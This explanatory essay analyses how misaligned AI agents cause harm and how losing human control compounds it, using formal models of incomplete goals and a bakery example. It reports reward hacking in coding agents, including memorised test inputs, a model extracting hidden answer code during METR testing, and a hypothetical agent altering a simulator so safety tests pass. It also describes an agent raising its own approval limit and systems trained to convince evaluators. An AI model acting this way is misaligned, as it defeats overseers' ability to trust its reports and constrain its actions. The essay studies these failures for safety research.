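# How misaligned AI agents cause harm, and why the harm grows when people give up control

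## What misalignment, autonomy and human control mean

An AI agent is a software system that takes a goal from a person, plans its own steps, and acts on other systems or people to achieve it. Companies already sell agents that organise meetings, write social media posts and deal with customers. An agent is misaligned when its behaviour departs from what people want. The amount of harm this causes depends on what the agent can reach and whether anybody can notice and step in.

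Suppose the owner of a small bakery tells an AI purchasing agent to keep ingredient costs down. The agent finds flour for 20% less from a mill that packs it on a line also used for almonds. The agent's goal does not include avoiding allergens. If the owner reviews orders before they go out, she sees the warning on the product sheet, refuses the order and adds a rule about allergens. This takes her two minutes. Now suppose she lets the same agent, with the same goal, order without her approval. It buys the flour and cancels the contract with the old mill to avoid paying twice. The new flour arrives on Monday. By the time a customer falls ill on Wednesday, the bakery has sold three days of bread with labels that do not mention nuts, and the old mill has given the bakery's delivery slot to someone else.

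### Where the claim comes from

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), four researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, write in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the harms of misalignment "may be further compounded" once a system has full autonomy, meaning that people have given up all control over it. They make this general claim in a single sentence while discussing autonomous weapons, which can engage targets without meaningful human control, and they offer no measurement to support it there.

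"Compounded" means that misaligned goals and absent supervision interact, which is a stronger claim than that each is bad. Taking the owner out of the bakery does little harm if the agent works towards everything she cares about, but a great deal if it does not. A fair test would hold the agent and its goal fixed, vary only how much control people keep, and compare the harm.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a case from 1980, when computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by checking one warning system against another. The case is a good reason to keep people involved in such decisions, but it isn't an example of misalignment, because the computers were malfunctioning rather than pursuing the wrong goal.

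### Misaligned with whom, and about what

The sentence cites *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024) for the word "misalignment". In that paper, Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues object to calling an AI system simply aligned or misaligned, because people disagree with one another and a system that suits one person may work against another. They adapted a model that measures how much a human population disagrees about a topic. In their version, the population can include both people and AI systems, all of which they call "agents", and the disagreement is about a goal within one "problem area", such as buying groceries.

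The basic score for a problem area is the probability that two agents, picked at random, hold incompatible goals there. Each pair of goals has a conflict value c, from 0 for fully compatible to 1 for mutually exclusive. Each agent also has a weight w, from 0 to 1, for how much it cares about the area. With the weights included, the score M is an average over pairs:

M = (sum over all pairs of c(i, j) × √(w_i × w_j)) ÷ (number of pairs)

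A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The square root is the geometric mean of the two weights, which keeps a pair's contribution low when one side hardly cares. Kierans and colleagues count each pair twice in both the numerator and the denominator, which gives the same result.

Their worked example has three agents: a customer, a retailer, and the retailer's recommender system. When the customer buys groceries, she wants convenience at a low price and the retailer wants profit. When she browses household goods late at night, she wants to avoid impulse purchases and the retailer wants to sell stock. The recommender's goal in both areas is to maximise the basket's value at checkout.

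| Pair | Groceries | Household goods |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.1 × √(0.8 × 0.9) = 0.085 | 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.32 |
| Customer and recommender | 0.1 × √(0.8 × 1.0) = 0.089 | 0.9 × √(0.6 × 1.0) = 0.70 |
| Retailer and recommender | 0.1 × √(0.9 × 1.0) = 0.095 | 0.3 × √(0.7 × 1.0) = 0.25 |
| Score (average of the pairs) | 0.09 | 0.42 |

The mean of the two areas is 0.26. Kierans and colleagues chose these inputs to illustrate the method, so the numbers are not findings about any real shop. The example shows that misalignment is a relation between parties. The recommender's goal and its weight stay the same in both areas, but its conflict with the customer goes from slight to severe because the customer wants something different in the second. The retailer, who owns the recommender, is not fully aligned with it either.

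A score also depends on whom the analyst counts. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that AI incidents often harm third parties, groups or society at large rather than the system's users. In one of the paper's cases, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. A score that counted only Google and the people searching would leave out those outlets.

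One weakness of the measure is that averaging across areas can hide a life-threatening conflict. Kierans and colleagues' second example considers conflicts between autonomous vehicles and pedestrians in eight areas, from hitting a pedestrian to blocking a route. With their weights, and assuming complete conflict, a single vehicle and a single pedestrian score 0.70 on pedestrian collisions but only 0.21 over all eight areas, because the pedestrian has little stake in most of the others.

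A worse problem is that the formula can miss harm done by an agent that lacks a relevant goal. Kierans and colleagues assume that an agent without a goal in some area conflicts with nobody there, and their simulations treat a missing goal as a goal of weight zero. The bakery's purchasing agent has no goal concerning allergens, so the formula as it stands gives it zero misalignment with the allergic customer in that area, even though that is where it does the damage. Kierans and colleagues do allow a modeller to let a missing goal conflict with other goals, but the zero weight would still cancel the term. It seems safer to define misalignment by behaviour, as a gap between what an agent does and the goals of the people it acts for or affects, in a given area of life, whatever the cause.

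The formula has no term for control, which matters most for the claim about compounding. Kierans and colleagues say their model leaves out hierarchy and power relations, and they measure goals at one moment, not events over time. The bakery gets the same score on the evening the owner reads the order and on the evening she goes home. So the work that Mitchell and colleagues cite supports their use of the word "misalignment", but "compounded" needs evidence from elsewhere.

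### Misuse and lack of skill

Other failures can produce the same bad bread. Suppose a rival baker breaks into the purchasing agent and instructs it to buy spoiled flour. That is misuse, because a person directs the harm. Misuse and misalignment can overlap, since on a relational definition the hijacked agent is now aligned with the rival and misaligned with its owner, and Kierans and colleagues say that an agent may be aligned with an adversary. It is more useful to distinguish them by whether some person intends the harm and steers the agent towards it, which nobody does in the almond case.

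Or suppose that the agent misreads 25 kilos as 250. It had the right goal but made a mistake, which is incompetence rather than misalignment. One way to distinguish them is to imagine a more capable version of the agent with the same goal. Greater capability would fix the misreading, but it would only help the misaligned agent deliver the almond flour sooner and at a better price. The two can be hard to tell apart on a single occasion, because the owner sees only the wrong delivery.

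Official schemes do not divide AI harms this way. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science for governments, separates malicious use from malfunctions, but puts both reliability problems and loss of control under malfunctions. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) presents a 29-item form, drawn up for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) so that countries would record AI harms in the same way. In one item, the person filling in the form states whether somebody used the system in an unintended or wrongful way. In another, they state how the system relates to the incident. The options for that item include "direct cause", "human error" and a combined entry for overreliance and intentional misuse, but not misalignment. Anyone counting misaligned agents from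 such reports would have to read the free-text descriptions and judge case by case.

### Autonomy and the powers that people keep

Writers on AI have not agreed on what an agent is or how autonomous one can be. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, still find no standard definition. They compare OpenAI, which describes agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks for the user, with Anthropic, which stresses that a language model directs its own process and tool use. Mitchell and colleagues require only that the software can make plans suited to its context in an environment that is not fully predictable. This covers planning but not action. The definition at the head of this section includes action because an agent must act before it can harm anyone.

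*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions of AI agents published since 1995 and finds some notion of autonomy in every one. It describes autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. Autonomy can also mean how much an agent does between one point of human involvement and the next. This depends on how people have set the agent up, and for questions of harm it matters more than the software's capacity.

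Human control consists of four powers: to see what an agent is doing, to approve or refuse an action, to stop or redirect the agent, and to undo what it did. These powers depend on one another. When the baker goes home on Thursday, she has deliberately given up only the power to approve. She could still stop the agent, but because she isn't watching it, she sees no reason to. By Wednesday she can see everything the agent is doing and stop it, but she can't undo much of what it did, because customers have eaten the bread and the old mill has given her slot to someone else. Changing the agent's settings can't restore the power to undo, which depends on the world outside the software.

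Mitchell and colleagues grade agents by how much the AI model determines what the program does, and they note who is in control at each level.

| Term | What the model does | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Has no effect on the program's course | Human |
| Router | Decides the basic course of the program | Human: how functions run; system: when |
| Tool call | Decides how functions run | Human: which functions run; system: how |
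| Multi-step agent | Decides whether to continue and what comes next | Human: which functions exist; system: which to run, when and how |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writes and runs new code | System |

The last line is drawn at code because, up to the multi-step agent, developers control the code that the agent can use. They can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code may act in ways that its developers did not foresee.

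Even so, the final cell of the table does not follow from the cell beside it. An engineer can let an agent write and run code on a sealed machine and inspect the results before anything leaves it. That agent creates new code, but a person still holds all four powers. Mitchell and colleagues partly address this elsewhere in the paper, where they refer to code "beyond predefined constraints". The opposite case is harder to reconcile with the table. A purchasing agent that only calls an ordering function someone else wrote ranks as a multi-step agent at most, yet it can run for a whole weekend with nobody able to see or stop it. In their sentence on compounding, full autonomy means that all human control is ceded, so people keep none of the four powers. An agent with modest abilities can be fully autonomous in this sense.

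The OECD's scale looks at the set-up directly. OECD (2024), whose text dates from 2022, defines autonomy as the degree to which a system can act without human involvement, and takes over four levels from aviation research:

- No-action autonomy: the system only recommends, and a person uses or ignores the recommendation.
- Low-action autonomy ("human in the loop"): the system acts if a person agrees.
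- Medium-action autonomy ("human on the loop"): the system acts unless a person vetoes.
- High-action autonomy ("human out of the loop"): the system acts without human involvement.

The step from low to medium is bigger than the wording suggests, because it changes what the agent does when nobody answers. If the baker has gone home and does not reply, an agent at the low level buys nothing, while an agent at the medium level buys the almond flour. How much control a veto gives a person depends on the time and information they have to use it.

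This scale is also incomplete, because it measures the power to approve or refuse but not whether anyone can see what the system is doing or reverse the result. It does not specify whose control it measures either. In slides on the framework, OECD (2022) places a credit-scoring system at the medium level, names a bank employee as the user, and records that there is no way to opt out. The bank presumably holds the veto, and the loan applicant has no share in it. Control, like misalignment, is relational, so one person may have a lot of control over a system that harms another person who has none.

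Perset and colleagues used the same four levels in their incident form, so researchers could in principle compare harms across levels of autonomy. However, only seven of the form's 29 items are mandatory, and the autonomy level is not one of them.

### Ceding control and losing it

Ceding control means giving up some or all of the four powers, by choice or by habit. Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Either can happen without the other, though people tend not to distinguish them in everyday speech.

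A household with a heating controller, which the OECD framework lists among systems that regulate other devices, has ceded control without losing it. The household sets a temperature in October and may not think about the boiler again until spring. Nobody watches the burner or approves each firing. But anyone who feels too warm can turn down the dial, the house cools within hours, and the overheating does no lasting damage.

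People can also lose control without giving it up. Suppose the bakery owner is more careful this time, requiring her own approval for any order above 500 euros and reading every request. The agent, which has access to the account settings for its job, finds a bulk discount on an order of 3,000 euros, raises the approval limit to 5,000 and buys. She lowers the limit and the agent raises it again. She can no longer constrain the agent, even though she gave up nothing. This is active loss of control, in which the system itself works against human direction. It can happen simply because a limit keeps the agent from getting a lower price, even if the agent has no malice or wish for power.

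Passive loss of control happens when people stop exercising control or can no longer do so, without any resistance from the system. It often starts when someone gives up control for good reasons. Suppose the baker's agent works well for two years. She stops reading the orders after about a month. The employee who used to deal with the mills leaves, and she does not replace him. The agent moves all the contracts to suppliers that accept orders only through its own software. When she later has cause to stop the agent, the stop button works, but by the end of the week she has no flour and nobody who knows how to order any.

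## How a wrong or incomplete goal turns into harm

The bakery's purchasing agent had a goal about cost and none about allergens. Its goal was a proxy objective, which is a measurable goal that an agent receives or learns in place of everything people care about. Nearly all the goals people give to software are proxies, and many do good for a while. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of when an agent that pursues a proxy must eventually leave people worse off.

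### A model of an incomplete goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model the world as a list of L numbers, s = (s_1, ..., s_L), one for each attribute of the world that a person values. For the baker, the attributes might be low costs, fresh bread, safety for allergic customers and good relations with the mill. Her utility U(s), a single number for how good the world is for her, rises with each attribute. Each attribute i cannot fall below a floor, b_i.

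The model represents limited resources with a second function, C(s), which also rises with every attribute, and it allows only states where C(s) ≤ 0. Once C(s) reaches 0, the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

The baker acts only through her agent, whose reward depends on just J of the L attributes. The other attributes are "unmentioned". The agent changes the world gradually and, given enough time, raises its reward as high as the resource limit allows. It gets no reward for protecting an unmentioned attribute, and lowering one can free resources for the attributes that raise its reward.

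Theorem 1 covers the case in which the agent's path settles at some final state s*. Then, for every unmentioned attribute k,

s*_k = b_k

so everything the goal leaves out ends at its floor. The proof is short. Suppose the agent came to rest with customer safety still above its floor. It could lower safety a little, which frees some resources, and spend them on cutting costs. The new state is possible and earns a higher reward, so the agent had not finished optimising, which contradicts the assumption that it had come to rest.

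Ending at the floor may be harmless. If food inspectors keep safety high whatever the baker orders, she loses little. Theorem 2 identifies when the loss has no limit. Choose any level of utility u, however low, and call optimisation "u-costly" if every path that maximises the reward eventually brings the person's utility down to u or lower. Under the theorem, each of these two conditions holds exactly when the other does:

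- For every u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.
- For every u, every continuous and strictly increasing reward based on fewer than L attributes, and every unmentioned attribute k, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever b_k < B.

A compact set fits inside a finite region and includes its own boundary. Here, compactness means that if the agent changes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. This condition fails if, for example, utility is U = x + y, where x is savings and y is safety, and the only limit on possible states is x + y ≤ 0. The agent could then keep raising x and lowering y by the same amount forever while utility stayed at 0. The possible states with utility of at least −1 form an infinite strip, which is not compact, so a loss of utility is not guaranteed.

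The condition on b_k means that at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall a long way. The proof uses both conditions. Compactness guarantees that, among the states with utility of at least u, one gives the agent the highest reward. From that state the agent can still lower an unmentioned attribute, if the floor leaves room, and use the freed resources to earn more. Its best reward therefore lies outside the acceptable states, and an agent that keeps optimising has to leave them.

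### A recommender with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is the sum, A + B + C + D. Users' attention and the space on the screen are finite, so A² + B² + C² + D² cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers reward the system only for A and B.

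Before anyone optimises the ranking, diversity and well-being are high. The starting values and path below illustrate this set-up and are not taken from the paper. The attributes start at (2, 2, 6, 6), and none can fall below 0. A and B rise together, while C and D share what remains under the limit.

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Reward (A + B) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
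| 4 | 5.83 | 8 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The agent's early changes help the designers. The starting state uses only 80 of the 100 units, so A and B can each reach 3.74 before anything else has to fall. Utility peaks at 20, the highest the limit permits, at (5, 5, 5, 5). The reward there is only 10 and can still rise, so the agent continues. By the end the designers are worse off than before they switched the system on, but their dashboard shows only the reward, which has risen at every step.

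Utility starts to fall because of changes in what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivity, which is how much utility an attribute adds for each unit of resource it uses. In this example, the sensitivity of an attribute with value s is 1/(2s), so it shrinks as the attribute grows. At the start, a unit of resource adds three times as much utility when it goes to revenue as when it goes to diversity. Once revenue reaches 7 and diversity falls to 1, it adds only a seventh as much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the sets in Theorem 2 are compact if sensitivities fall towards zero in this way and some technical conditions hold.

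The recommender example is presented as meeting the conditions of Theorem 2, but it does not quite fit. The model requires C(s) to rise with every attribute, and the example's C(s), a sum of squares, does so only for values above zero. Pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them, so the agent would stop at zero even if the floor were much lower, which limits the loss in this example.

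A second illustrative example, with two attributes, does show unlimited loss. Utility is x + y, the limit is exp(x) + exp(y) ≤ 2, and the agent is rewarded only for x. The best state is (0, 0), with utility 0. Since exp(y) is always above zero, exp(x) must stay below 2, so x can never reach the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. As x approaches that value, y has to fall faster and faster. When x is 0.5, y is about −1.05 and utility is −0.55. When x is 0.69, utility is −4.4, and when x is 0.6931, it is −8.6. That last increase of about 0.003 in reward lowers utility by more than 4 units, and further increases lower it without limit, even though the reward itself is bounded.

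### How far the assumptions hold

Real agents do not optimise completely, and the recommender's owners would have been better off if the agent had stopped halfway. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a version of this for goals that score outcomes and not the actions leading to them. The baseline is the best an agent can do without any information about its environment or its designer's wishes. Such an agent is useless but mostly safe, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. Under a mild condition, however little information a proxy may carry about what people want, an agent optimising some proxy within that limit, at some level of pressure, does better than this baseline. The paper calls this result "Goldilocks' Law".

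The law promises that a good stopping point exists, but it doesn't locate one. In the recommender the right place to stop is 5, and nothing in the reward marks it. Imperfection also protects people less as agents improve. Marklund and colleagues' main theorem gives the minimum information, in bits, that a fixed goal must carry about people's wishes if a very capable agent is to stay out of catastrophe. Simplified, the bound is

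information ≥ D ÷ p

where D grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer, and p is the best chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome. In a complicated world p is tiny, so the requirement is enormous. The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome tells the agent nothing about any other, which is far too pessimistic for a system trained on human writing. Marklund and colleagues relax this by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. The bound keeps its form, and they argue, without proving it for every case, that it stays very large.

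In one hypothetical example, an agent maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent probably couldn't get such changes accepted.

Theorem 2 also requires a low floor, meaning that losses can be very large, but many losses are limited. When they are, the outcome depends on where people begin. If the recommender starts at (2, 2, 3, 3), with utility 10, the same agent with the same incomplete goal still ends at a utility of 14.1, so its owners are better off. An incomplete goal does the most damage to people who already have plenty of what it omits. Even a limited loss can be intolerable, since the allergic customer could die.

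Designers can also tell an agent to limit its side effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an agent that must keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. Write s_J for the attributes in the goal, s_K for the unmentioned ones, and s_K(0) for their starting values. Proposition 2 then uses the reward

Ũ(s_J) = U(s_J, s_K(0))

which is the person's own utility with the unmentioned attributes frozen. As long as the agent leaves those attributes alone, reward and utility are the same number, so any gain in one is a gain in the other. In the recommender, C and D stay at 6 while A and B rise to 3.74 each. Utility ends at 19.5, almost the best possible. In the two-attribute example, the agent starts at the best state and can do nothing at all, which is the right answer.

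For this protection to work, the reward must weigh the mentioned attributes correctly against one another, or the agent may sacrifice one for another. The agent must also avoid disturbing things that nobody has listed, because a baker who remembered to freeze allergen safety could just as easily have put it in the goal. Researchers have tried to achieve this by penalising any large change to the world, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that to remain hard to do reliably. In the same model, a person who regularly checks the results and changes the goal can also prevent the loss.

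Other models of proxies, which formalise Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, give milder results. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the proxy and the true goal as two quantities that differ by an error, and examines what happens to the true goal as an agent selects for higher and higher proxy scores. In the strong case, the true goal falls to its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that the outcome depends on the tails of the distributions, or how common extreme values are. If extreme successes are more common than extreme errors, the top scores mostly belong to real successes and optimisation stays useful. As extreme errors become more common, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. These models leave out the competition for resources that Theorem 2 depends on. How far a real proxy can safely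 be optimised depends both on its errors and on whether the things it omits compete with the things it measures.

### Goals that an agent learns wrongly

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from training that rewarded the right one, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts two similar cases. Agents that had learned to find cheese in the upper-right corner of a maze kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. Gopher, a language model that had learned to ask for missing values before evaluating an expression, still asked a question when no value was missing.

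Training cannot always rule this out, because two goals may earn exactly the same reward on every training example. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct. Even if all its training labels are right, the agent may have learned to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. The two goals lead to different answers only on code that the engineer would misjudge.

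The paper's formal definition requires the agent to be competent at some other goal in the new setting, so a failure caused only by lack of skill doesn't count. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows how experimenters can check this. They first confirm that the agent performs well where the intended goal and the suspected proxy call for the same behaviour, then score it on the proxy in levels where the two differ. The agents in this study did well on a proxy that had never been part of the training reward, which is much stronger evidence of a wrong goal, rather than clumsiness, than a single bad delivery would be.

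Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems apply to some of these cases, because they do not depend on how the agent got its goal. An agent that has learned to care about J of the L attributes behaves like one that was given that goal. But the model assumes that the agent always wants more of something people value. Reaching the right-hand end of a level is not valuable in itself, so the theorems do not cover an agent that has learned to do that. The remedy also differs. A designer who left out allergens can add them, but if the agent has learned the wrong lesson, there may be nothing in the written goal to correct.

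Training on human feedback can produce either problem, because people reward what looks right to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct but no better at answering correctly. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how agents fail, points out that over a long run even a small difference between the intended and the learned goal can affect many later actions before anyone detects it. A second model that scores each step of an agent's reasoning could be a safeguard. According to the review, however, the evidence for such models comes mainly from mathematics, where each step can be right or wrong on its own, and does not show that they would notice an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

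### Failure without a stable goal

All these agents are steady: they pursue the same wrong goal from start to finish. Agents also fail erratically, in ways that serve no goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind of failure dominates as models become more capable and tasks get longer. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

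error = bias² + variance

Bias measures the mistakes that recur from one attempt to the next, and variance measures how much the attempts scatter. A model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no pattern.

Hägele and colleagues tested several models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on exam questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the less consistent its errors were. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The effect of size was mixed. In one family of models, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to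 imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias (consistent error) fell faster than their variance (inconsistent error), which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than how to pursue it steadily. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

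The paper drew criticism on the forum LessWrong. In *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the measure is only a ratio, so a model with almost no error would count as highly incoherent if its remaining error was random, and that would not make it safe. He also argues that coherence stayed the same or rose with model size in most of the experiments. A commenter adds that a perfect player of a game that rewards bluffing would look incoherent, because good play in such games is partly random. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result on reasoning length. A long chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one, in which case the scatter in answers comes from the questions, not the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues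 that it lumps together failures with different causes and fixes.

Members of the team replied to RobertM that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that they had overstated some implications, and they revised their blog post. They still call the link between task length and inconsistent errors extremely robust, and they describe the effect of model size as complex. That seems a fair reading of the data. The experiments measured how consistent the errors of some 2025 models were on tasks with known answers, which is weak evidence about whether a far more capable agent would pursue a wrong goal.

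These results also don't weaken the case about incomplete goals. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks in which, they believe, the stated objective was essentially the intended one. When the two differ, they expect the resulting bias to cause most of the remaining errors as models improve, because more capable models make fewer errors of every other kind.

The distinction does matter for catching errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several attempts at a question, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, but bias did not change. Suppose the baker asks for ten draft orders. If the agent picks almond flour at random in one of them, that draft will stand out from the other nine. If the goal omits allergens, all ten may choose almond flour, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Even when repetition helps, it works only for drafts, because the baker can't place a real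 order ten times and average the results.

### Agents that pursue the test and not the task

Coding agents provide the clearest current evidence about proxies because they work to pass automated tests, which stand in for what the developer wants. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high score without doing the intended task.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a simple parser to an operating-system kernel. Each agent received a written specification and visible tests that each covered one feature. Hidden tests combined the same features, as real use would, without adding any requirements. For a database, a visible test might check that the program can join two tables, while a hidden test might check that it can join them, group the rows and filter the groups. Every agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests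 but worse on the hidden ones, and the gap grew with the size of the task. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution needed fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Above 25,000 lines it reached 100 points, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that relied on memorised test inputs.

Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. A memorised table is plainly an attempt to satisfy the test, but a program whose features don't work together may only show that the agent lacked skill. More capable models had smaller gaps, as one would expect if lack of skill is part of the problem. But even the strongest models had a gap, and more attempts did not reliably close it. In several settings the worst cases got worse as the agents kept working towards the visible score, much as the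 recommender's owners lose more the longer it runs.

The rate of reward hacking varies widely between models. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), a small study of more recent coding models, found that nearly all of them sometimes tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in training environments where they could get access to the answer. If so, they learned the wrong goal because the training goal was badly specified.

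Cheating can also spoil the measurements that people use to judge an agent. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the suite has more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

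| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest of the three estimates is about 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same runs of the same model. METR does not consider any of them a robust measure of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. It also cautions that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR reports changing no conclusions as a result.

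In tests like these, the direct harm is slight. Marklund and colleagues note that most known cases of reward hacking are benign and that developers can usually fix the objective once they notice the problem. But METR found the cheating because its staff were looking for it. A company that releases software whenever the tests pass would release the memorising compiler, and would discover the fault when a customer tried to compile something new.

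## What human correction does, and what is lost without it

The owners of the four-attribute recommender could have kept their whole gain by switching it off at the right moment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model to include a person who can do this. The person checks the world at a fixed interval δ and sees everything that has happened so far. They can then keep the agent's goal, replace it, or switch the agent off, which leaves the world as it is. Until the next check, the agent pursues the goal it last received.

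This kind of correction does not work against every agent. An agent might ruin the diversity of a feed to earn one more cent. In the model, such an agent raises a rewarded attribute at a tiny rate ε while lowering an unmentioned one at the enormous rate 1/ε. However short the interval between checks, a small enough ε leaves the person worse off by the first check. A person who wants the best guaranteed result should therefore switch the agent off immediately, even though they then gain nothing (Proposition 3).

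Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the agent is "efficient", meaning that it lowers an unmentioned attribute only when doing so allows a higher reward, and by no more than that reward requires. An agent that also breaks things through clumsiness would violate this assumption.

Theorem 3 then identifies a good goal for the person to set. It relies on sensitivity, the utility that an attribute adds for each unit of resource it uses:

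sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂s_i) ÷ (∂C/∂s_i)

The person ranks the attributes by sensitivity in the current state and puts the top J into the goal, with the same weights they have in the person's utility. As long as the J-th attribute is strictly more sensitive than the next one, there is a region around the current state where any efficient move that raises the reward also raises the person's utility. Within that region, the agent moves resources from attributes where a unit is worth less to the person to attributes where it is worth more. The sensitivities change as the world changes, but this matters little over a short distance, because the gain grows in proportion to the distance moved while the error grows with its square.

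Proposition 4 turns this region into a rule about time. If the agent changes the world at a speed of at most v, it can move at most v × δ between checks. The person is certain to be better off at the next check if

v × δ < r

where r is the distance from the current state to the nearest edge of the region. An agent that works ten times as fast therefore needs checks ten times as often.

### How often a person has to look

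Suppose the recommender raises revenue and engagement quality each by 1 per hour. This rate and the starting state of (2, 2, 6, 6) are illustrative. The two rewarded attributes are the most sensitive ones at the start, so the goal follows the recommendation from Theorem 3.

| Hours since the start | Utility | Time until utility is back down to this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 5 hours |
| 1 | 18 | 3 hours 41 minutes |
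| 2 | 19.7 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| 3 | 20 | None, because this is the peak |
| 4 | 19.5 | Already falling |
| 5 | 16 | Already falling |
| 5.07 | 14.1 | The agent has finished |

A person who checks every hour sees at hour 3 that all four sensitivities are equal, and stops the agent at a utility of 20. If the person first checks at hour 5, utility is down to 16, no better than at the start. With no checks, utility ends at 14.1 about four minutes after hour 5. The damage speeds up as the sensitivities move apart. Diversity is falling by 1 an hour at hour 3 and by 7 an hour at hour 5, while the reward climbs by a steady 2 an hour.

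The last column also shows that the safe interval shrinks as utility improves. At the start, a person could leave for nearly five hours and still find utility higher when they returned. By hour 2 the agent's record looks excellent, but the same goal is now safe for less than two hours. Someone who checked every two hours and kept the goal at hour 2 would find utility slightly lower at hour 4 than at hour 2. In this example, it would be a mistake to check less often after a few good results, though it is natural to do so.

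A person who arrives at hour 5 can still change the goal. If they reward diversity and well-being instead, and the agent works at the same speed, the world reaches (5, 5, 5, 5) after four more hours. The late check wastes six hours but does no permanent damage, because the agent in this model can reverse any change. Real communities may not recover as fully once their members have left.

If the agent works ten times as fast, utility peaks after 18 minutes and is back at 16 after half an hour. A person who checks every hour finds it at 14.1, the same as if they had never checked. To stop the agent at the peak as before, they would have to check every six minutes.

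Ceding all control means that δ has no limit. The goal never changes, so the model reduces to the version without a person, in which, under the conditions of Theorem 2, utility can fall without limit. The recommender's loss is limited, but it allows a fair test of the claim about compounding:

| Final utility | Hourly checks | No checks |
|---|---|---|
| The goal includes all four attributes | 20 | 20 |
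| The goal includes revenue and engagement only | 20 | 14.1 |

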